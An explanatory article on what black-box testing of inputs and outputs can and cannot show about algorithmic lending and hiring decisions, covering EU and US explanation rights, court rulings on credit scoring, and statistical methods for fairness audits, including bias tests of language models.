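# Limits of black-box evaluation for explaining algorithmic decisions to regulators and affected people

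## What black-box evaluation is

Black-box evaluation means judging a computer system only by its inputs and outputs. Journalists, academics, regulators and companies' own staff use it on systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. They submit applications to the system, or collect applications it has already processed, and study the results without reading the code. The method is attractive because the owners of such systems rarely want outsiders to read their code. It is harder to say whether the method can also explain decisions to an authority that supervises a lender or to a person the lender turned down, and the answer depends largely on what counts as an explanation.

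Black-box evaluation is older than machine learning. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box*, a British guide to ways of assessing algorithms, traces it to audit studies in social science, in which researchers send employers identical job applications under different names and compare the replies. The researchers learn which names get interviews without learning what the employers were thinking.

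### A decision model and a refused applicant

A decision model is a computer rule that turns facts about a person (its inputs) into a decision or a score (its output). A person may write the rule by hand, or a machine-learning program may derive it from past cases. The organisation that builds the model is its provider, and the organisation that uses it to make decisions about people is its deployer. A bank that writes its own scoring rule is both. An affected person is anyone the model helps to make a decision about.

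Take a lender that approves an application when

3 × income − 2 × debt + years at address ≥ 10

with income in thousands of euros a month and debt in tens of thousands of euros. Ana earns 3,000 euros a month, owes 20,000 and has lived at her address for two years, so her inputs are 3, 2 and 2. Her score is 9 − 4 + 2 = 7, and the lender refuses her.

This rule is a simplified example. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes more than 130 factors, according to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). But because this rule fits on one line, the reader can see all of it and judge how much an outsider could recover.

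Even here, the output an evaluator sees depends on what the lender discloses. Ana may receive only "refused", or the 7 as well. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes among evaluators who see only the decision, those who see the score behind it, and those who see the raw number that a learned model computes before converting it into a probability. Ana's 7 and another applicant's −20 look the same to someone who sees only decisions.

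It also matters how much of the decision process an evaluator treats as the box. *Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions* (Rieke, Bogen and Robinson) describes a mortgage process in which a system scores a credit file, the score is combined with details of the application, and a human analyst reviews the numbers before the final decision. The score is therefore an output of one system and an input to the next. Similarly, a job applicant may send in a CV and receive a rejection without seeing the scores in between. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules do not settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Ana's case is simpler because her lender's formula alone decides her application.

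### Kinds of access

White-box access means access to a model's inner workings, such as its code, weights or decision rules. For Ana's lender, it would mean reading one line. Weights are the numbers a model multiplies its inputs by; in the lender's formula they are 3, −2 and 1. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to a model's weights to crash-testing the car and then inspecting every part.

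Many forms of access fall between these extremes. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "grey-box" for limited views of the inside. They also add a separate category, outside-the-box access, which covers material surrounding the model, such as training data, design documents and internal test results. At Ana's lender, this might include the repayment records someone used to choose the weights, or the memo that proposed counting years at an address.

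Researchers disagree about whether access to source code counts as white-box access. Cen and Alur say it does, while Casper and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access. The distinction matters little for a large neural network, because code without the weights reveals little about how the network behaves. But the code of a hand-written rule is the rule itself, so anyone who reads it has white-box access.

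Documentation and training data are no substitute for access to the model. Cen and Alur note that the same training data can yield many different models, depending on choices made during training, so an evaluator who has the data but cannot run the model will not know whom it rejects. Documentation can still reveal questionable design choices. In an example they give, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, and the company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider with the design documents could have questioned that weighting early on.

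An investigator's access depends largely on their role. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats the model's owner as the typical white-box investigator. A company that deploys somebody else's model sees its own logs and settings but not the internals. An external regulator who arrives after an incident usually starts with inputs and outputs and needs the owner's cooperation for anything more. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes similar distinctions but adds that outsiders sometimes observe real-world behaviour that never appears in the owner's controlled tests. A regulator with statutory powers can also demand documents and question staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls this wider exercise a "regulatory inspection", as distinct from a "bias audit", which compares inputs with outputs. Ana has less access than any of these investigators because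 she has only her own set of inputs and one output.

Companies resist deeper access, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call the resulting dispute unresolved. They treat access as a scale that runs from the output alone to the raw score and then through successive intermediate layers of a neural network.

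### Observed cases and chosen queries

An evaluator who cannot see inside a system can get inputs and outputs in two ways. Observed cases come from real decisions and are not chosen by the evaluator. Examples are the lender's files on last year's applicants and Ana's refusal letter. Chosen queries are inputs that the evaluator makes up and submits to see the output. For example, the evaluator could resubmit Ana's application with five years at her address instead of two, leaving the rest unchanged.

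Definitions of black-box access often mention only querying a system with inputs the evaluator chooses. Cen and Alur define it by "queries of the auditor's choice", and Casper and colleagues also have the evaluator design the inputs. Rieke and colleagues define black-box testing more broadly, as any examination without access to a system's structure or code. It can use a large historical record as well as inputs that the examiner generates. The broader definition is better here because many evaluators have records but cannot submit inputs.

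New York's hiring rules make the same distinction under other names. As Cen and Alur describe them, an audit must use "historical data", meaning data from actual use of the tool, and enough of it for a statistically significant result. The auditor may use "test data", which includes invented applicants, only when there is too little historical data, and the published summary must then explain why and describe how the auditor obtained the test data. There can be too little historical data even when there are many applicant records, because the rules forbid auditors to guess an applicant's sex or ethnicity from other details, and applicants who never stated theirs are left out of the relevant comparison.

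Affected people can also supply observed cases. In the UK and the EU, they can request the personal data that an organisation holds on them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, presents these requests as a source of evidence for researchers who cannot see a company's internal systems.

Cen and Alur observe that a firm's human recruiters could misreport their preferences when tested with sample applications, whereas tests of an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. That holds if the program that answers the evaluator is the same one that handles real applicants. An evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs has to trust that it is, or establish it some other way.

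### Two meanings of "black box"

The phrase "black box" is also used to describe models, which causes confusion. Rudin notes that people use it both for models too complicated for any human to comprehend and for models their owners keep secret. Some models are both. If a complicated model is public, people can see which inputs it uses and try to analyse its parts. A simple, secret model might take only a minute to understand, but outsiders cannot see it and may not even be able to query it. Rudin cites evidence that COMPAS is a simple, secret model. The rule Ana's lender uses is also one, as long as the lender does not disclose it.

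The remedies therefore differ. If a court ordered the lender to disclose its formula, people could quickly see how it works. The same order against the owner of a large neural network would produce a file of numbers that nobody can follow. Rudin notes that owners who want to keep a model secret also have a reason to make it more complicated, because outsiders can reconstruct a very simple model relatively easily.

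Black-box *evaluation* describes the evaluator's position, and the system itself need not be complex or secret. An evaluator can test even a published formula using only its inputs and outputs, as people often do with software.

### Four questions in one word

When someone asks for an explanation of an algorithmic decision, they may be asking any of the following:

- What does the system do in general?
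- Why did this person get this result?
- Was the stated rule the one that the organisation used?
- Is the rule justified?

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, an article on European data protection law, distinguishes explanations of how a system works in general ("system functionality") from explanations of individual results ("specific decisions"). Before anybody applies, a lender can explain that its system weighs income, debt and time at an address, and uses the score to grant or refuse loans. It can normally explain Ana's result only afterwards, by saying that her income added 9 points, her debt subtracted 4 and her address added 2, which left her 3 short. The article makes an exception for simple rules that the provider discloses in full, since anyone can then work out the result in advance. This exception would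 cover the lender's formula but not most learned models.

An account of this kind can be clear and still be false. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) imagines a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her for insufficient credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. She understands the reason but cannot verify it or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Suppose Ana's lender prints its formula on the refusal letter. It may still have run an older formula that day, or a manager may have waived the threshold for a friend whose score was also 7. The arithmetic in Ana's letter would look the same either way. *Accountable Algorithms*, by Joshua Kroll and colleagues (2017), is mainly concerned with whether an organisation applied its announced rule, and whether it applied that rule to everyone.

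Finally, suppose the lender did apply the rule it printed. Ana may still ask why two years at an address should count for less than five. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas distinguish this difficulty from inscrutability. A model is inscrutable when nobody can give a sensible description of its rules, and nonintuitive when the description is available but makes no sense to the people who read it. The lender's formula is scrutable, but its third term may still strike Ana as absurd. Selbst and Barocas argue that an account of the model alone can't explain why its rules are what they are, so one has to ask how the developers arrived at it.

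Justification also covers the choice of what the model predicts. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) discuss models that used people's health care costs to measure how much care they needed. Costs may not adequately reflect needs, and a model can predict costs very well without helping the people who need care most.

### Who asks, and what for

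Ana and a regulator may both ask for an "explanation" but want different things. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the people who build a system ask whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, while the person it is used on wonders whether the treatment was fair and what to do differently next time. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) write that an explanation might help such a person understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what would have to change for a better result.

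Contesting a decision and improving the next one require looking for different things. If Ana wants a loan next year, she can accept the rule and look for something she can change. Earning 1,000 euros more a month would bring her score to exactly 10, and so would three more years at the same address. If she wants the refusal reversed, she has to suspect a mistake and find it. If she owes 2,000 euros and a clerk typed an extra zero, her debt input should have been 0.2 and her score 10.6, and the lender should have approved her. Such mistakes are not rare. Rudin calculates that if people filling in the COMPAS survey mistype one factor in a hundred, more than half of all surveys will contain an error.

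Huang and Grote call these two aims recourse, which concerns a future decision, and contestability, which concerns a past one. Someone seeking recourse can treat the lender as a helpful adviser, but someone contesting a decision is the lender's adversary, and the lender may have reasons to hide its errors. On Huang and Grote's account, she doesn't have to prove the error at this stage, only present enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review, regardless of what the law requires the lender to tell her.

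A regulator wants to know how the rule affects everyone who applies, so advice about Ana's salary is of little use to it. It might ask, for instance, whether counting years at an address excludes people who have recently arrived in the country, even though the formula doesn't mention nationality. Huang and Grote place this under justification, which concerns the use of a model for a whole population, and they note that who bears the burden of proof depends on the question. Developers and deciding organisations have to show that a model is reliable, but a person who receives a wrong decision usually has to discover the error themselves.

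## What the law says an explanation must contain

Ana's right to an explanation in the EU comes mainly from two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 22 bars decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects on a person or affect her to a similar degree, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with her explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let her put her case, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

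The GDPR doesn't define "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a paper whose title denied that a right to explanation existed, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi took the phrase to cover only how a system works in general. They argued this partly because only the GDPR's preamble, which isn't binding, mentions an explanation of the decision reached. The EU's highest court has since read the phrase more generously, in two cases about credit scores.

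### When a score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy credit scores instead of calculating their own. SCHUFA, a private German company, sells them estimates of how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

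If SCHUFA was right about that, it had made no decision, so Article 15(1)(h) did not apply to it and it owed OQ no explanation. The lender had made a decision, but lenders generally don't know how a score was produced. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, by holding that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

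That finding is black-box evidence, since anyone with enough observed cases can see how closely refusals follow scores. Inputs and outputs can therefore help settle who must explain a decision. They are less useful for producing the explanation, and the SCHUFA judgment contains little on what an explanation must include.

The case also involved Paragraph 31 of the German Federal Data Protection Act, which concerns whether a scoring rule is justified. It allows scoring only with data "demonstrably relevant" to the behaviour in question, using a scientifically recognised statistical method, and forbids scores based on address data alone. A German lender using Ana's formula would have to show that years at an address help predict repayment. The lender would need repayment records to do this, because the formula's outputs show only whom it approved. The provision may not last, because the German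 court had serious doubts about its compatibility with Article 22.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused to give a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had run an automated check and found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

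Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little of use. It had sent her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this fell short of Article 15(1)(h). The ruling became final, but the company supplied nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then sued the city, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out exactly what the company should hand over.

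It appointed an expert, who drew up a list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to add a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's, so that she could check all this.

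According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good. Yet the operator had relied on an assessment that she could not afford 10 euros a month. By comparing these two outputs, without the formula, the Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's account was contrary to the facts. The comparison cast doubt on the company's explanation but could not supply the correct one.

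### "Actually applied"

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU held that people in CK's position have a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for them. The organisation must concisely and intelligibly describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The court derived this from the purpose of the access right. Article 22 gives her the right to contest the decision, and she can't do so effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

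That formula covers two of the questions people ask when they want an explanation. The organisation must tell the person why she got her result, and it must describe the rule it actually used, which may differ from the one it advertises. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the "actual" assessment and the one based on equal weighting.

An organisation does not meet its duty to explain just by handing over the algorithm. The CJEU ruled that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining. It is less clear how this applies to a formula as simple as the one Ana's lender uses, but a letter that printed it with her three inputs filled in would probably be enough. For a large learned model, white-box access alone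 would not give the customer the explanation the court requires.

The court then suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call such a statement a counterfactual explanation. Ana's lender, for example, could say that it would have approved her with 1,000 euros more a month. This matters for black-box evaluation because an evaluator could find that out with chosen queries alone.

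Accounts of the judgment differ on how much weight the suggestion carries. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, treats it as a required part of every explanation. The court's own press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states only that such information "could in particular be appropriate", which is closer to the judgment's wording. The suggestion is an option for the national court, and it is in slight tension with the duty to let the person understand which of her data the organisation used. If Ana learns only that a higher income would have helped, she still doesn't know that the lender counts her years at an address.

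The expert's request for a means of checking was less successful, so the law entitles CK to a true account but gives her little with which to test it. The list of other people's scores would have helped with this. If Ana had the lender's formula and a year of other applicants' inputs and scores, she could recalculate every score, and any mismatch would suggest that the lender had not always applied the formula or had recorded something wrongly. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to determine that it is accurate. The CJEU's answer repeats the duty to explain what was "actually applied" but does not mention checking. CK may separately demand her personal data, to see that they are correct, and the credit profile that went to the operator.

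### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet also invoked secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case and the result must not be a refusal to provide any information.

An organisation that believes its explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the material to the supervisory authority or court. That body weighs the organisation's interests against those of the affected person and decides how much that person may see. In the case law on which the CJEU relied, a national court may order full or partial disclosure to the other side, but only as far as effective legal protection requires. The staff of data protection authorities are bound by professional secrecy.

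An authority can therefore receive the formula and the scores while the customer gets a few plain sentences. The commentary on the case calls this a first step, noting that credit agencies have long refused to disclose how they weigh their data and that consumers still can't demand the weights directly. Disclosure to the authority could also make it possible to verify what the customer is told. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority should do this, but the CJEU addressed only the balancing of interests. An authority that holds the formula, CK's data and the company's letter can check whether they agree. With only the inputs and outputs, it could notice a contradiction but, like the Vienna court, could not resolve it.

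### What Austrian authorities made of the two judgments

Two weeks after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the credit agencies' trade association. The authority wrote that it would now hold explanations to a high standard. A general description of the scoring procedure would probably not be enough, and the explanation had to address the individual's case. Companies that claimed trade secrets would have to submit them to the authority. It also reminded companies that it could fine them for failing to explain or cooperate.

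Austria's highest administrative court has been stricter about who may ask for an explanation. Its judgment of 11 June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) concerned a man who had requested information from a credit agency. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019. A lower court had found that the company might automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments, and held that the agency therefore owed him an explanation. The agency objected that the right must concern a concrete decision, and that it wasn't enough that the score might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to one.

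The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed with the agency and overturned the judgment because nobody had established that an automated decision about this man had been made, or how it had affected him. The mere possibility of such a decision does not trigger Article 15(1)(h). The court had taken the same position in December 2025 and May 2026.

This limits how much observed cases can help an individual. Records of a thousand other customers might show that the retailer always follows the score, which would help to prove that any score it uses counts as a decision. They don't show that the retailer refused this customer anything. Ana has a refusal letter, so she could show that she was refused. If a website never offers a shopper payment by invoice, the shopper may not realise that there was a decision to ask about.

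The commentary on *Dun & Bradstreet* also points to Article 18 of the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which gives borrowers another way to get an explanation. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask it for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, and for a review of the decision. National rules under the directive apply from 20 November 2026. The duty falls on the lender even if it bought the score from another company, so lenders will need more information from their suppliers than the score itself.

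### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that included a new version of Article 22. The existing article gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, which the CJEU treats as a prohibition in principle. The Commission's version would instead list the conditions under which such decisions are allowed. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Arendt, calls the change a clarification, while European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, saw it as a change to the structure of the law.

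The national governments appear to have resisted the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, had dropped them. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments kept the existing definition of personal data and added rules on AI training, but does not mention Article 22. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), one aim of the position is to protect trade secrets, which could matter for cases like CK's.

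None of this is law yet. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its position, and an item of 17 November 2026 on *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page of the news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR amendments as planned. For now, the existing Article 22 and both judgments apply. Article 15(1)(h) covers automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)", so changing those paragraphs may also change the scope of the right to an explanation.

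### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one for assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants or deciding on public benefits. Critical infrastructure systems are listed there too, but Article 86 excludes them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide this right elsewhere, so the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet* will often take precedence.

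Article 86 still fills a gap, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. In the mortgage process that Rieke and colleagues describe, a human analyst reviews the numbers at the end. If the analyst weighs them rather than simply following the score, Article 86 can apply even though Article 22 may not.

The person again wants to know why she got her result, but the answer now has to include what people did with the model's output, which tests of the model can't reveal. An evaluator with records of both scores and final decisions could work out how often analysts depart from the score, but not what the analyst did with Ana's file. Finding that out requires asking the analyst or reading the notes, which is a form of outside-the-box access.

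It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. Under the original Act, it applied from 2 August 2026. A second omnibus law, separate from the GDPR proposal, then postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Council of the EU put that law forward for adoption in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a note dated 22 June. The new date for the systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027, the same date as in the compromise text described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. For systems that are high-risk as parts of regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

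The Commission's proposal postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, among the remedies. But the first of the postponed sections contains the rule that makes a system high-risk. Under the proposal's wording, a refused applicant could argue that Article 86 has applied since August 2026, because it refers directly to the list in Annex III. The lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant can be confident of the right only from December 2027.

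### Reasons for refusal in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled American applicants to a statement of specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving her complete application, and either state the principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards is not enough. The duty covers decisions by people as well as by machines, so nobody has to establish first whether a decision was automated.

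The official commentary on Regulation B requires that the reasons relate to factors the lender actually considered. For scoring systems it accepts two ways of choosing them. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below applicants who only just passed, or those on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants. The choice can matter. Suppose the points from Ana's formula compare with those of other applicants like this:

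| | Income | Debt | Years at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | −4 | 2 | 7 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 12 | −5 | 3 | 10 |
| Average of all applicants | 9 | −3 | 6 | 12 |

Ana lost the most points on income when compared with applicants who only just passed, where she is 3 points behind. Compared with all applicants, she is level on income and 4 points behind on years at her address. The lender could truthfully give either income or years at her address as the main reason for refusing her. An outsider who saw only Ana's inputs and the decision could not check that choice, because it depends on other people's points. The lender can easily work out the main reason if its formula simply adds up points for each input. If it uses a learned model whose inputs interact, it first has to decide how to divide the score among them.

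The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, took the position in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. Circulars are only guidance, but the statute itself requires lenders to give reasons, so that duty still binds them in 2026 even if the Bureau changes or withdraws its guidance.

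American notices can be very short. The commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In an example that fits Ana's case, the lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. She would learn which factor hurt her but not how many more years the lender wanted.

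## What inputs and outputs can show

An evaluator who can submit applications to Ana's lender can find out how many years at an address it requires. They resubmit her application with three years, then four, then five, changing nothing else. The lender refuses the first two applications and approves the third, so it requires five years.

The evaluator got this answer without seeing the formula or relying on anyone's account of it, which is the best argument for black-box evaluation. Staff may misunderstand their own model, and documents may describe an older version, but the outputs come from the system that makes the decisions. The simplest tests also work the same way on a one-line formula and on a neural network that nobody can interpret.

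### One case can disprove a claim

A single case can refute a general claim about a model, without statistics or a theory of how the model works. Suppose Ana's lender advertises that it never refuses anyone who earns at least 4,000 euros a month. An evaluator applies with a monthly income of 4,000 euros, debts of 30,000 euros and two years at their current address. The score is 12 − 6 + 2 = 8 and the lender refuses the application, so the advertisement is false.

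Observed cases can also show that a stated explanation is false. If a lender states that its decisions depend only on income, debt and years at the address, then two applicants with identical inputs must get the same decision. If one got a loan and the other didn't, the statement is false. Their files don't reveal whether the cause was a fourth input, an older formula or a manager's intervention.

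In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) asked four small language models to approve or refuse real American mortgage applications and to pick reasons for each refusal from a standard list. A version of Llama adapted for finance often picked credit history, although the applications contained no information about it. Every such answer is a counterexample to the idea that the model takes its reasons from the application.

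Examples that fit a general claim about a model usually can't prove it. A thousand approvals of people earning 4,000 euros or more would not prove the lender's advertisement true, because the evaluator may have missed the rare applicant who earns that much and is refused. The exception is a model with so few possible inputs that the evaluator can try them all.

### Estimating an approval gap

A regulator usually wants to know how often something happens, which a single case cannot show. The approval gap, which technical papers call the demographic parity gap, is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If a lender approves 60% of men and 52% of women, the gap is 8 percentage points. An evaluator can estimate the gap from a random sample of decisions and work out in advance how large the sample has to be.

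Suppose the evaluator samples n people from each group, and the approval rates are p₁ and p₂. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

The margin is largest when both approval rates are 50%. To get it down to 2 points then, n has to be 1.96² × 0.5 / 0.02², or about 4,800 people in each group. If the lender approves around 90% of both groups, about 1,700 in each is enough. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the sample. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's complexity, so a neural network with billions of weights needs no larger a sample than Ana's formula.

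Testing whether a gap exceeds some permitted tolerance takes a different calculation, because the evaluator also has to decide how often they are willing to miss a real violation. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total sample across both groups. With the usual settings (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of catching a real violation) it is

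[(1.96 + 0.84) × (σ₁ + σ₂) / (gap − tolerance)]²

where σ is √(p(1 − p)) for each group. In their example, a model that predicts whether Americans have a high income says yes for 44% of White people and 35% of Black people. Detecting that gap against a tolerance of zero takes about 855 people. But if the tolerance is 5 points, the true gap is 7 and the approval rates are near 50%, the formula gives about 19,600. What makes a test expensive is a gap close to the limit.

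Small groups increase the sample size needed. Black people made up about 7% of the data in that example, so a simple random sample would need almost 70,000 people to include 4,800 of them. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend sampling each group separately. An evaluator who has few cases and ignores the uncertainty can get a verdict that depends on chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) reports that for one small group in the COMPAS data, a fixed-threshold test signalled a violation in roughly half of the random splits.

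An evaluator can often save queries by not fixing the sample size in advance. In the procedure in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, the auditor checks after each answer how well the results so far fit a gap within the tolerance and how well they fit a larger one. The auditor declares a violation once a larger gap fits 16 times better, and clears the model once a gap within the tolerance fits nearly five times better. The researchers tried this on neural networks that predict income, comparing men with women. They allowed a gap of 5 points and a maximum of 4,000 queries, and repeated each audit 20 times. For two of the networks, the average number of queries before the audit ended was:

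| Data set | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Raw numbers behind the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California survey | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult benchmark | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

Audits that used fewer queries were also less certain, though outright mistakes were rare. With decisions only, the California audit found the violation in 75% of runs and was inconclusive in the rest, while a fixed sample of 4,000 found it every time. When the researchers compared men and women only among people who really had high incomes, the gap on the Adult data was 7.5 points, not far above the tolerance, and 80% of the decision-only runs ended without a verdict.

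The audits that used scores or raw numbers compared the groups' average outputs instead of measuring the approval gap. These averages can differ even when approval rates are the same. For example, if two applicants from one group score 9 and 11 and two from another score 9 and 31, Ana's lender approves half of each group, although the average scores are 10 points apart. A regulator with a rule about approvals would still have to check the approval rates.

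### Choosing the most informative cases

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for auditing language models that uses a model's earlier answers to choose the next cases to test. Random sampling ignores those answers. The method estimates the difference between groups in how well the model ranks cases, for example how reliably it scores toxic comments above harmless ones.

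The auditor trains small stand-in models that closely match every answer received so far. One has the largest group difference that still fits the answers and another has the smallest, so the true difference should lie between them. The auditor then submits the cases on which the two disagree most, adds the answers, and trains again, which narrows the range with each round.

On a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, the method needed an average of 144 queries to come within 0.02 of the true difference, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. The researchers also tested GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model, on guessing people's occupations from short biographies. The method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748, but it did worse than random sampling for the first hundred or so.

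The commercial test is the more realistic one, but the true differences there were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 can be as large as the difference the auditor is trying to measure. Hartmann and colleagues also caution that their range is not a guarantee when the stand-ins are very different from the audited model. The method saves queries, but the auditor still needs a pool of suitable texts labelled with the correct answers and each person's group. In their tests, the pools held about 50,000 texts.

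### Changing one input

In a paired test, the evaluator submits the same case twice with one input changed, as with Ana's years at her address. Since nothing else changed, the years caused the different result. Comparing real applicants who have lived at their address for two years with others who have lived at theirs for five would give much weaker evidence, because the second group may also earn more.

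Paired tests also need smaller samples than comparisons of separate groups. If a change alters the decision in one pair out of ten, about 960 pairs are enough to estimate its net effect to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,800 people in each of two separate groups. But the two methods measure different things. If a lender's formula doesn't use nationality, changing only the nationality on an application will never change the decision, even if the lender approves foreigners far less often than citizens.

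Agarwal and colleagues used this design with 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave each application to the language models twice, keeping the applicant's income, loan and debts the same. The second version changed only two facts about the neighbourhood, its share of minority residents and its income relative to the metropolitan area. The replacement figures came from a mostly White neighbourhood in the same area with a similar income level.

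Three of the four models refused the original version significantly more often than the altered one. The largest difference was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions about equally often but gave different reasons. When it refused both versions of a New York application from a Hispanic neighbourhood, it cited the catch-all reason "Other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered copies. An evaluator who looked only at approvals would have missed this difference in reasons.

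The design rules out differences between applicants as an explanation but leaves others possible. Neighbourhood income could still vary slightly within a pair. The applications also lacked credit scores, which real underwriters use, and the researchers note that this may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers tested small open models that they ran themselves, so the results don't show how any particular lender treats its applicants.

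Evaluators can vary several inputs together to find effects that depend on combinations. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a language model rates loan applications from 0 to 100. Every applicant has the same income, debts, savings and credit score. Age, race, gender, citizenship and education each take one of two values, which makes 32 possible applicants. Tests that changed only race or only gender could have missed the result in the title, which involves a combination of race, gender and education.

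Paired tests do not always find a difference. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a test in which versions of Google's Gemma model received mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically White or a typically Black name. Approval rates were nearly the same. This is useful evidence in a lender's favour, although it covers only the names and applications in the test.

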